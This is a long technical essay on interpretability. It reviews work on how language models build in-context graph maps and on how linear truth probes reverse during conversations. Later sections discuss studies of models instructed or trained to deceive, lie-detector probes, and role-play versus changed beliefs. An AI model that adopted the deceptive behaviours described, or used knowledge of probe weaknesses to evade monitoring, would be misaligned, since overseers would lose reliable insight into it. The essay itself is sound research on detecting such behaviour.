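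Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that the arrangement of the representations changes as the context grows, which several groups have confirmed. The second is that the new arrangement causes the correct predictions. The third, and strongest, is that the model can also use the arrangement for other tasks, such as naming the word two steps away.

If the arrangement of the representations does not drive the behavior, even an abrupt reorganization would not explain an abrupt change in the model's answers, and watching for a reorganization would give little warning of such a change.

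### Removing and transplanting activations

Researchers test causal claims by changing something inside the network and measuring the output. One method is ablation, which removes a component. In zero ablation, researchers set the output of chosen attention heads to zero and let the rest of the network run as usual. They can also ablate a few directions by subtracting each vector's components along them. A drop in accuracy suggests that the model was using the removed part, but the removal could also have disturbed later layers, so a good experiment also removes something arbitrary for comparison.

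Activation patching transplants a component. The experimenter runs the model on a "clean" prompt, saves a vector, and inserts it at the matching place while the model processes a different, "corrupt" prompt. If Δ is some measure of the output, the effect of the transplant is

effect = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupt) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupt)

An effect of 0 means the transplant changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the corrupt run now gives the clean run's output. Patching can show where the information that determines an answer is located, but not what form that information takes.

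### Induction circuits

Andy Arditi, in a post for ICLR Blogposts, argues that the model can trace a graph without any map of it. The proposed mechanism is an induction circuit, which combines two kinds of attention head. Suppose "apple bird" occurs early in the walk and "apple" comes up again later:

1. At "bird", a previous-token head attends to the position just before and adds information about "apple" to the vector for "bird".
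2. When "apple" comes up again, an induction head attends to positions that carry the information "the word before this was apple". One of them is "bird".
3. The induction head copies "bird" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next word.

If the walk has also contained "apple house", the circuit can divide the probability between "bird" and "house", both of which are valid answers.

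To find the heads involved, Arditi gave Llama-3.1-8B 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens. A head scored highly for induction if, at each repeated token, it attended to the token that had followed the first occurrence. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by this score and, separately, by attention to the previous token, then removed the top heads while the model read walks on the 4×4 grid.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the two-component plot |
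|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Guessing among the 16 words would score about 0.19. Both kinds of head clearly matter far more than random ones.

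The most informative result comes from removing the top 32 induction heads, which left the grid in place but cut accuracy by more than half. The grid is therefore not enough for good predictions. It may still be necessary, because removing the previous-token heads damaged both the grid and the predictions.

It also does not show that copying is the whole mechanism. Accuracy was still twice chance and kept rising with context without the top induction heads, though it leveled off without the top previous-token heads. Weaker induction heads or some other process may explain the remaining accuracy.

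Induction heads matter outside graph tracing too. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found that removing these heads hurt few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens, especially in models built by duplicating or looping layers. Function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task shown in the examples, also remained important. Copying may therefore explain graph tracing but not how a model adopts a persona.

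### How mixing neighbors produces a map

The same post offers an explanation of the grid. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbor. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's vector then contains the word itself plus an average of its neighbors. If e_i is the original vector of word i, and the word has d_i neighbors, the mixed vector is

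e_i + (1/d_i) × (the sum of its neighbors' original vectors)

Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The two-component plot showed no pattern before the step and a clear 4×4 grid after it.

A line of four words, apple–car–bird–water, is small enough to work through by hand. The words start with four unrelated vectors of equal length:

| Word | Before mixing | After mixing | Position on the leading component |
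|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| car | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| bird | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| water | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 |

Before mixing, the squared distance between any two words is 2, so the vectors contain no information about the words' order on the line. After mixing, the squared distance is 0.5 or 1 between neighbors, 2.5 between words two steps apart, and 4 between the two ends. The leading principal component puts the words in the right order and accounts for 91% of the variance, so the result looks like a map of the whole line even though the calculation used only each word's immediate neighbors.

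Two observations suggest that something similar happens in the real model. Arditi plotted individual vectors instead of averages and found that those for "math" in the sequence "plane math" tended to lie between the average for "plane" and the average for "math". jackransome compared the planes that held the map in repeated runs and found that they nearly coincided when the same words were in the same places, but were barely aligned when those words were in new places. jackransome had not expected this but could explain it by neighbor mixing.

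The four-word example shows why. Its leading direction is apple + car − bird − water. If the same words formed the line bird–apple–water–car, the leading direction would be apple + bird − car − water, which is perpendicular to the first.

The formula is still a heavy simplification, as Arditi acknowledges. A real head transforms the previous word's vector before adding it, and the transformation discards much of the vector. A real network also has many heads and layers, with MLPs between them.

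### Why the grid appears late

Neighbor mixing does not explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, a gap that Arditi acknowledges.

Park and colleagues' averaging method makes the gap harder to dismiss. They averaged the vectors over the last 50 tokens, whether the context contained 200, 400 or 1,400. If each vector held only a word and its predecessor in fixed proportions, the averages would look much the same at all three lengths, because all 50-step stretches of a long walk are statistically alike. The grid became clearer as the context grew, so the older text must have contributed to the vectors.

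The theory by Yang and colleagues suggests what that might be. Attention can reach much further back than the preceding word, and the theory assumes that a head at "car" divides its attention among earlier occurrences of "car", earlier occurrences of its neighbors, earlier words in general, and the first token of the text. As the context grows, the attention to neighbors averages over more occurrences, which gradually removes chance variation.

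Each layer repeats the averaging. In the four-word line, one mixing step multiplies the slowly changing pattern (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1) by 1.5, but multiplies the pattern (1, −0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives both ends the same value, by only 0.5. Each repetition therefore triples the slow pattern's size relative to the other. Yang and colleagues prove that the faster-changing patterns vanish relative to the slow ones as context and depth grow without limit.

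This would explain why the words' ordinary meanings fade. The experimenter places the words at random, so their meanings mostly vary quickly from one node to the next, and repeated averaging suppresses them. The theory also accounts for the squeezed edges of the grid, which Park and colleagues had attributed to fewer visits to the outer words. According to Yang and colleagues, the number of visits matters because attention gives more weight to neighbors that occur more often, so the model in effect averages over a slightly different graph.

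The theory fills part of the gap by explaining why older text should sharpen the map. But it concerns only how the map forms, and the proof would still hold if no later layer used the map.

### Deleting the map

A direct test is to delete the directions that contain the map. Park and colleagues report that, in a preliminary version of this test, changing the representations along the top principal components affected how well the model predicted valid neighbors.

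The experiment by jackransome is more informative because it has a control. Three directions accounted for 93.3% of the variation in the top components pooled from ten runs with the same words in the same places. Removing those three directions cut accuracy on 1,500-token prompts from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left accuracy at 89.7%.

The experiment then combined this with the removal of what jackransome calls copy heads. The accuracies suggest that these are Arditi's previous-token heads:

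| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| The three map directions | 69.5% |
| Top 2 copy heads | about 55% |
| Top 32 copy heads | 28% |
| Top 32 copy heads and the three map directions | 20% |

The damage from the two kinds of removal seemed to be additive. jackransome concludes that the copy heads produce most of the behavior and that the map is a significant part of how they do it.

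This is the strongest evidence that the map plays a role in graph tracing, but the control is too weak to make it conclusive. Removing three random directions out of 4,096 takes away, on average, less than a thousandth of a vector's squared length, which changes almost nothing. The map directions, however, were chosen because the words differ a great deal along them. A fairer control would remove as much of each vector as removing the map directions does.

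Deleting the map also deletes other information. In the four-word example, the leading direction is a combination of the words' original vectors, and deleting it removes a quarter of each vector's squared length. The model might then do worse because it confuses one word with another. The deletion could also erase some of the information about the preceding word that induction heads use. In that case the prediction would depend on the deleted directions because the model uses them for copying, and the map-like shape would still be a by-product.

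### Two graphs in one prompt

*Belief or Circuitry?* tries to distinguish copying from knowledge of the whole graph by putting walks on two competing graphs in the same prompt. The prompts alternate between 100-token stretches of a walk on a 4×4 grid and a walk on a 16-node ring, in varying proportions. The paper concludes from behavioral, geometric and intervention evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses two mechanisms in parallel, an induction circuit and a representation of the graph's overall structure.

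The behavioral evidence comes from fitting the log-odds equation to each graph separately. The paper lets the starting log-odds depend on the graph's complexity C, the number of bits needed to list its edges:

b = b₀ − λC

At 4 bits per edge, C is 96 for the grid, which has 24 edges, and 64 for the ring, which has 16. The paper interprets the positive fitted λ as a bias against complex graphs, a bias that copying would not produce. But with only two graphs, b₀ and λ can fit any two starting values, so a positive λ means only that the grid started lower than the ring.

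Copying could also make the grid slower to learn than the ring. Counting both directions, a walker can take 48 different steps on the grid and 32 on the ring, so after the same number of tokens each step on the ring has appeared about 1.5 times as often. A model that must see a step several times before it can copy it would learn the ring first.

The paper also finds that the grid's transition comes later when the ring supplies more of the text. Copying can explain this delay, although the paper argues that it can't. If only half the text comes from the grid, a model that copies gets half as many grid steps per token and needs a context twice as long. The paper's equation includes the same delay, because it counts only each graph's share of the tokens.

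The geometric evidence is the pair of structures at right angles in the evenly mixed prompts. The paper argues that copying would have blended them into one. The four-word example shows otherwise. Suppose half the text follows the line apple–car–bird–water and half follows bird–apple–water–car. Each word's vector becomes the word itself, plus half its average neighbor on the first line and half its average neighbor on the second. The table gives each word's position along two directions:

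| Word | Along apple + car − bird − water | Along apple + bird − car − water |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| car | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| bird | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| water | −0.5 | −0.25 |

From highest to lowest, the order in the middle column is apple, car, bird, water, and the order in the right-hand column is bird, apple, water, car. Both lines are intact and at right angles to each other, and each direction accounts for 42% of the variance. Simple mixing can therefore store two maps in separate directions without using information about either line as a whole. The separation is unusually clean with these four words, and two larger graphs would probably overlap somewhat.

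Principal components are also orthogonal by construction, so structures that appear in different components will always seem to occupy orthogonal subspaces. The paper does not measure the angles between the two structures, leaving that to future work. Its normalized energy did not fall as the context grew, which also does not support the idea that the map and the behavior develop together.

The patching experiment used 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts. Each pair had one prompt from the clean graph and one from the corrupt graph, both ending on the same word. The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred that word's neighbors on the clean graph to its neighbors on the corrupt one, then transplanted the vector at the final position. The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

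The high values in late layers are almost inevitable. The logits at a position depend only on that position's vector after the last layer, so transplanting that vector would carry over the whole preference, whatever mechanism produced it. Layer 30 is close to this case because only one layer follows it.

The paper gives more weight to its finding that, in late layers, the transplant also favored neighbors whose edge to the final word never appeared in the corrupt prompt. But those edges did appear in the clean prompt, the source of the transplanted vector. A walk of 1,400 tokens takes each possible step about 29 times on the grid and 44 times on the ring. An induction circuit could have found the neighbors in the clean prompt, and the transplant would then only have copied its output into the corrupt run.

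A stronger test would leave an edge out of the clean prompt as well. On a grid, a model that had seen three sides of a square might infer the fourth, but one that only copied from its context could not. The context would have to be fairly short, because a long walk that never crosses an edge is evidence that the edge doesn't exist.

The steering experiment used the average difference between grid and ring vectors, taken from 1,000 contexts of each kind. Adding five times this difference to the final position in new ring contexts recovered 0.449 of the gap between the ring and grid preferences. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and a vector computed from shuffled labels recovered −0.006, so the difference vector has some causal influence on the preference.

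The influence is modest, however. Adding the difference once, which matches the actual average gap between the two kinds of context, recovered only 0.087. If the original preferences for grid and ring were about equally strong, the model would be indifferent at 0.5, and even the strongest steering would have left it slightly in favor of the ring. A vector that only weakened the model's preference for ring neighbors could have produced most of this effect. The paper notes that a single vector had much less effect on specific unseen edges.

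The two-mechanism conclusion may be right, but none of these experiments requires the second mechanism.

### Inert representations

Graph tracing is a poor test of whether a model can use a map, because the model can do well by copying. Lepori and colleagues therefore studied situations where copying doesn't help. They call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert if it doesn't, even when a researcher can decode it. A flexibly deployable representation is also deployable in contexts other than the one that produced it.

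The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In one version, the walk was part of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The four open models tested predicted valid words reliably in the first version but struggled in the second, even when the context was extended to 1,500 tokens. The word representations followed the graph equally well in both versions or, if anything, slightly better when the walk was in the user's message.

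The same map therefore appeared with both good and bad predictions. Induction circuits could plausibly explain the difference. When the walk is in the user's message, formatting markers separate its last word from the reply. The token just before the answer is a marker, so an induction head that matches the current token has no earlier step of the walk to find. If repeating the walk's last word at the start of the model's reply restored accuracy, the missing match would be the likely cause.

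In the second experiment, called adaptive world modeling, the prompt followed the walk with up to ten pairs of words related by a rule, such as "two steps down", and the model had to apply the rule to another word. The open models reached about 40% accuracy on the 4×4 grid for rules of one or two steps and generally did poorly elsewhere. For the one-step rule, picking a neighbor seen in the walk at random would already score 33% on that grid and 53% on a line of 16 words.

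Some models scored above 75% on the same grid when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The map also matched the grid less closely when the words appeared in the example pairs, so the model did not fully carry it over to the part of the prompt where it needed the map to apply the rule.

Lepori and colleagues then tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out their reasoning before answering. These models did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were near-perfect when given the coordinates, and from the walk alone they could usually say that the words formed a grid. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tested models' internal vectors are not public, so we can't tell from these results whether they contained an unused map.

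Calling the map "inert" is a causal claim, and most of this evidence is indirect. The map can influence an answer that is still wrong, so poor accuracy does not prove that it had no effect. To show that it had none, an experimenter has to remove the map and see whether the answer changes.

### Demonstrations that put the map to use

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, a direct response to Lepori and colleagues. Their coauthor Core Francisco Park was also first author of the original graph-tracing paper.

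They kept the two-step task but put complete solved examples in front of it. Each example had its own walk, pairs showing the rule, and an answer. The fruit names were placed differently on the graph each time, so the model could not reuse positions from one example in the next. They also excluded questions whose answer appeared exactly two places before or after the starting word in the walk, so the model could not answer by copying the word at that distance.

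In the main experiment, accuracy rose on all five graphs and for all three Qwen3 models as the number of examples went from 0 to 32, with smaller gains toward the end. But the map of the final walk did not improve by the usual measures of reorganization. Its normalized energy stayed about the same, and so did the success of a probe that predicted which words were neighbors.

The map did move to different directions, so a probe trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them. The researchers suggest that later layers can read the map more easily in its new directions.

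They then erased the map from the final walk. Since one deletion can leave traces, they retrained the probe and deleted what it found, repeating this 20 times. As a control, they removed equally large components along random directions, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in jackransome's experiment. Erasing the map lowered the probability of the right answer more than the control did, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained solved examples.

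This is good evidence that a model can use such a map for a task that simple copying won't solve, and that the prompt affects how much the model uses it. Matsutani and colleagues call this use partial and acknowledge that some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely candidates. Their control also doesn't rule out that the erased directions carried other information relevant to the task.

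The map can therefore be present for some time before it has much influence on the answer. If a model started to use an existing map over the span of a few tokens, its behavior could change abruptly and energy would not show it. The published accuracies show no such change, but they cover only seven prompt sizes, each with up to twice as many examples as the last. To test for one, an experimenter would have to repeat the erasure at closely spaced context lengths and plot how much it lowers the log-odds of the right answer.

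## Probes with a cutoff, and directions whose meaning changes

A representation can move to new directions as the prompt changes. The map of the words did this in the experiment by Matsutani and colleagues. This shift can make a gradual change look like a jump, because a probe measures representations only along the direction fixed in its training.

For an activation vector h, a linear probe computes

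score = w·h + b

The weights w set the probe's direction and b sets the cutoff. Probes are commonly fit with logistic regression, where the score is the log-odds that the property is present. A sigmoid turns this score into a probability. A yes/no classification depends only on the sign of the score, much as the argmax depends only on which answer ranks first.

### A representation that turns steadily

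Suppose h keeps its length but turns by one degree with each example in the prompt. It points along the probe's direction at N = 0 and the opposite way at N = 180. With b = 0, the score is the length of w times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. The table assumes the two lengths multiply to 6.

| Examples (and degrees turned) | Score | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
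| 0 | 6.0 | 99.8% | yes |
| 30 | 5.2 | 99.4% | yes |
| 60 | 3.0 | 95.3% | yes |
| 90 | 0 | 50% | tie |
| 120 | −3.0 | 4.7% | no |
| 150 | −5.2 | 0.6% | no |
| 180 | −6.0 | 0.2% | no |

Every example turns the vector by the same amount, but the probe's classification flips only once, at 90 degrees. The probability falls from 90% to 10% over 43 examples. Even the raw score changes unevenly, because the cosine is nearly flat around 0 and 180 degrees. The first 10 degrees lower the score by 0.09, while the 10 degrees centered on 90 lower it by 1.05. To measure how fast the representation turns, an experimenter has to plot the angle.

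### Factuality during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues looked for changes along fixed directions in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind. They had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct, which made Yes and No right equally often. They gave Gemma every question with both answers and recorded its activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". They fitted a logistic regression to the activations from generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to separate factual from non-factual answers.

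Lampinen and colleagues summarize the result as a margin. If φ is the probe's score, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the factual and non-factual answers to question q, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The sum runs over all the questions in a set. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when the order has reversed. The constant b cancels in the subtraction, so the margin has no cutoff. A shift that affects both answers equally also cancels. This mattered in one conversation, where the scores of all answers drifted toward "non-factual". A fixed cutoff might have classified both Yes and No to the same question as non-factual, but the margin still shows which scored higher.

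Their first test was a three-turn prompt about "opposite day". In the first turn, the user asks for the opposite of every real answer and the model agrees. Each of the next two turns is a question with a false answer. The probe then scored false answers to new questions as more factual than true ones. A direction fitted to separate ethical from unethical answers also reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this first probe had picked up whichever answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labeled by the real facts, and used the new probe for the longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for questions on the topic became negative in both, while the margin for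 generic questions stayed roughly the same. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

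Replaying scripts from other sources had much the same effect as a conversation with Gemma, so the model did not have to write the conversation itself. The 12-billion-parameter version showed a somewhat weaker reversal. The smallest version, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change, possibly because it processes long contexts less well.

### How gradual the flips were

In the opposite-day conversation, the instruction alone removed much of the separation between true and false answers, and the two examples then moved the margin further in the reverse direction. In the longer conversations, the reversal took a few turns. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin moved back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Adding one exchange in which the model criticized its own claims about chakras moved the margin much of the way back,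 but it stayed negative.

The margin can therefore change a lot within one exchange, but this does not show that the network responds abruptly, because an instruction to lie, a change of speaker and a retraction are themselves abrupt changes in the conversation. The measurements also come between messages, so they can't distinguish a steady drift through a long reply from a jump at one sentence. The point where the margin becomes negative has no special status, since it is only where two averages cross. Because the margin is a sum, it can fall smoothly while individual questions flip at different turns.

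A finer test would be to replay each conversation one sentence at a time, ask the questions in separate copies of the conversation after each sentence, and plot the margin for every question.

### Three explanations for a negative margin

For example, early in the conversation the probe scores "No" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?", where qualia are subjective conscious experiences. Later it scores "Yes" as factual. The model may now treat the claim that it experiences qualia as true. It may instead be playing a character who would say yes, while still representing its usual assessment somewhere else. Or the way the model represents factuality may have changed, so that the probe's direction no longer stands for factuality on this topic.

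Lampinen and colleagues favor role-play as the explanation. The swings during the argument support this, since a lasting change of assessment should not reverse with every message. The partial recovery after self-criticism also supports it. Their experiments with fiction are less decisive. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the margin, and a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did. The margin should change little if the model isn't playing a character in the story, but also if it updates its assessments sensibly, because a story labeled as fiction is no evidence about the sun.

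If the direction had stopped representing factuality altogether, the probe should have failed on generic questions, such as science facts, but it kept working on them. The direction's meaning could still have changed for one topic only. The choice of layer also favored stability, because the researchers picked the layer where the probe worked best on generic questions in several contexts, including the conversations under study. This concern is modest because the results held across most later layers. When the researchers found the direction with an unsupervised method, which uses no labeled answers, the probe often did worse than chance on generic questions after a conversation. The stability therefore depends partly on the method used to find the direction.

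A probe's ranking can also reverse when the probe tracks a feature other than truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, these probes worked almost perfectly on similar statements but ranked statements containing "not" almost exactly backward. The failure disappeared in the middle layers. The model's knowledge of geography was the same for both sets, so the early probes must have tracked something about wording.

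### Refitting the probe at each length

One remedy is to train a new probe at every context length. To see what this can show, let D be the average difference between the representations of true and false answers. D might rotate 180 degrees while its magnitude stays constant, or it might shrink to zero and then grow in the opposite direction. The table gives the separation each probe finds, as a share of its starting value.

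| Examples | Original probe, D turns | Refitted probe, D turns | Original probe, D shrinks and reverses | Refitted probe, D shrinks and reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 135 | −0.71 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 180 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The original probe gives similar curves in both cases. The refitted probe distinguishes them, but only around the midpoint, where the information is either fully present in a new direction or gone. Testing only at the beginning and end would miss the difference.

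There is some evidence that such turns occur, but so far it comes from comparing layers and prompts, not many context lengths. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared Llama-3.1-8B under instructions to be honest and to lie. The directions from false to true statements were roughly parallel under the two instructions in the early and middle layers, then became perpendicular and finally nearly opposite in later layers. A perpendicular direction alone is weak evidence of a turn. Researchers also need to measure the length of D, because if D shrank almost to zero, random noise would also point it in a nearly perpendicular direction.

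In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured both the direction and the length of the difference between a model's activations just before a true answer and just before a false one. They compared prompts with and without a relevant passage. The two difference vectors did not fully align at any layer. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the passage increased the squared length by 1% to 34% on average across eight datasets. In the other three models, the length sometimes fell slightly. These results fit a change in direction better than a loss of separation between true and false answers.

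However, a refitted probe cannot distinguish a change in what the model judges to be true from a change in how it represents that judgment. The experimenter trains the probe on the correct answers. If the model came to treat every false claim as true and every true claim as false, training would reverse the probe's sign, and its accuracy would still be perfect. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* by Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) has this problem. They trained separate probes to predict a model's "True" or "False" output under neutral, truthful and deceptive instructions, and could predict it in all three cases. They infer that the factual signal survives deception. But when a model lies consistently, its output is the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained to predict the output would also predict the truth if its sign were reversed.

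A better test would train the new probe on generic questions placed after the long conversation, then apply it to the questions on the topic. If the code had changed for all questions, this probe would rank the topic answers correctly again. If it still ranked them backward, either the code would have changed only for that topic, or the model would be representing those answers differently from ordinary facts, because it had reassessed them or was playing a role.

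### When the training data cannot identify truth

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to separate the truth from the answer a model is meant to give. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the truth and the intended answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally cases could be tracking either one.

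Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen item with the property scores higher than one without it. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives 0. For a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards for deceiving rivals, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 at detecting the true bit when the model faced a rival, but 0.994 at detecting the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations, so the information was still present despite the ally-trained probe's near-zero score.

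The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a retained copy of a fact stated in the prompt. The experiment shows that the bit was recoverable, but not that the model believed it.

Refitting alone can produce a reversal. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts, with the weights unchanged. Probes refitted on ally trials for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while the original probe, fitted on a fifteenth prompt, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the original 0.986 on identical trials, although both were perfect on ally trials. In another task, the refitted probes did better, scoring 1.000 where an original probe scored 0.282. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both original and refitted probes.

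AUROC avoids a fixed cutoff but is still nonlinear in the separation between the scores of true and false answers. Suppose the scores in the rotation example are normally distributed, and the means for true and false answers start four standard deviations apart. AUROC would then fall only from 0.998 to 0.993 over the first 30 examples, but from 0.92 to 0.08 between the 60th and the 120th. A plot of margins against context length would show the early drift that is barely visible in AUROC.

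### Training at one length and testing at the others

Training a probe at every length and testing each one at all the others would show whether a flip comes from the model or the probe. If D turns by one degree per example, a probe trained at N = 0 flips at N = 90 and one trained at N = 40 flips at N = 130, so the flip point depends on where the probe was trained. If the model instead reorganizes suddenly at N = 90, both probes work until that point and fail afterward.

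No published study appears to have filled in such a grid for factuality, but a few have tested transfer across lengths for other properties. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained probes to estimate the distribution of the numbers a model would generate. One probe was trained on sequences of 10 to 20 items and the other on sequences of 3 to 40. Both were reasonably calibrated outside the 10 to 20 range, and the probe trained on that range was only slightly worse, mostly at lengths far from it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compared probes on much longer contexts. The best design trained only on short contexts had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for a probe trained on long contexts at 22 times the cost.

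Added text therefore need not ruin a probe, since its length matters less than how it changes the representation. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) trained probes on isolated words and applied them to words in sentences. At one layer, where little information from the surrounding text had arrived, the AUROC differed by a median of only 0.004 across 12 models. As more of the context reached the word's representation, the original probes fell well below probes trained on words in sentences. Changes in formatting can have a similar effect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), removing the numbering from a text cut a fixed probe's accuracy from 21–29% to 11–12%. According to the paper, such a failure does not prove the information is unrecoverable.

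As another control, Adarsh and colleagues replaced relevant passages with random characters, random words or passages about something else. In Llama-3.1-8B, passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned the truth direction 13 to 22 degrees further than these replacements did. Passages that agreed with its knowledge turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than the replacements did. Part of the turn comes from adding any text at all, and only the turn beyond that reflects what the text says. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) likewise found that truth probes responded to irrelevant preceding sentences.

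### Separating a role from a changed assessment

If a model is only playing a role, its usual assessment should still be recoverable while it speaks in character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 personas who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed each model's ordinary answer and its in-character answer after the same persona prompt, so a probe could not succeed by recognizing the prompt.

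Many earlier probes failed. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901, when each answer followed its own prompt, to 0.328. The researchers then trained a probe on plain facts and on questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer. This probe scored 0.976 and stayed above 0.900 in two Gemma models. One of these was Gemma 3 27B, in which Lampinen and colleagues saw the margin reverse.

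This is good evidence that a model can keep its usual assessment while playing a role. It is also puzzling, because the opposite-day examples in the earlier study's training data served much the same purpose as the forced wrong answers. The two probes read different tokens, and von Klinski and colleagues used single questions instead of long conversations. Running their probe on each turn of the chakra conversation could resolve the conflict. If it kept ranking the true answers higher while the other probe's margin reversed, role-play would be the best explanation.

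Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models historical personas through prompts, up to 32 biographical questions and answers, and fine-tuning. They scored the model's internal assessment of claims on a scale where its average false statement is 0 and its average true one is 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a persona raised the score of that persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, and prompts and biographical examples also had little effect. But in a version that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, the score of false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

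When challenged, the persona models defended the false beliefs 14% of the time, while the misaligned model defended its false claims 56% of the time. A changed assessment should affect both the probe reading and the response to a challenge, so a study of long conversations could challenge the model after each turn to see whether it defends the claim. The comparison is imperfect because the misalignment came from changing the weights. That training also rotated the truth direction by about 55 degrees, so Sturgeon and colleagues refitted and recalibrated the probe. The original probe showed an equal or larger rise, so a change in how the model represents truth is an unlikely explanation.

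### Intervening along the direction

Steering can test whether a direction's meaning changes with context length. If the meaning stays the same, adding the direction to the activations should shift the answers the same way at every length. If the encoding reverses at some length, adding the original direction there should have the opposite effect, while adding one refitted at that length should shift the answers as before.

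Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma along a direction that predicted a Yes answer from the token just before it. With an empty prompt, this pushed answers to the chakra questions toward Yes. After the chakra conversation, the same push moved them toward No. This fits a change in how the model encodes Yes and No better than simple role-play, since a push toward Yes should still produce more Yes answers when the model is playing a character. In the consciousness conversation, however, the push still moved answers toward Yes. The experiment also used a different token from the factuality probe, so it does not test the direction whose margin reversed.

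A refitted direction has to pass this test too, because a direction can detect the truth well but have little effect when used for steering. Jayabahu steered a model with a system prompt instructing it to deceive rivals, and measured how often it told a rival the truth when the bit was 1. Steering along the direction trained on both allies and rivals moved that share only between 37% and 52%. The ally-trained direction, which detected the truth less well, moved it between 16% and 93%.

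Yang, Chan and colleagues tried to connect the turn to behavior by copying the activity of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. A few heads produced most of the change in the answers, and the turn grew along with that change. The researchers conclude that the two have a common cause, and do not claim that the turn makes the model lie. An experimenter could also refit the direction at each context length and apply a push of fixed size along the old and new directions separately. The experimenter could then compare the resulting changes in the log-odds of the answer with those from an equally large random push.
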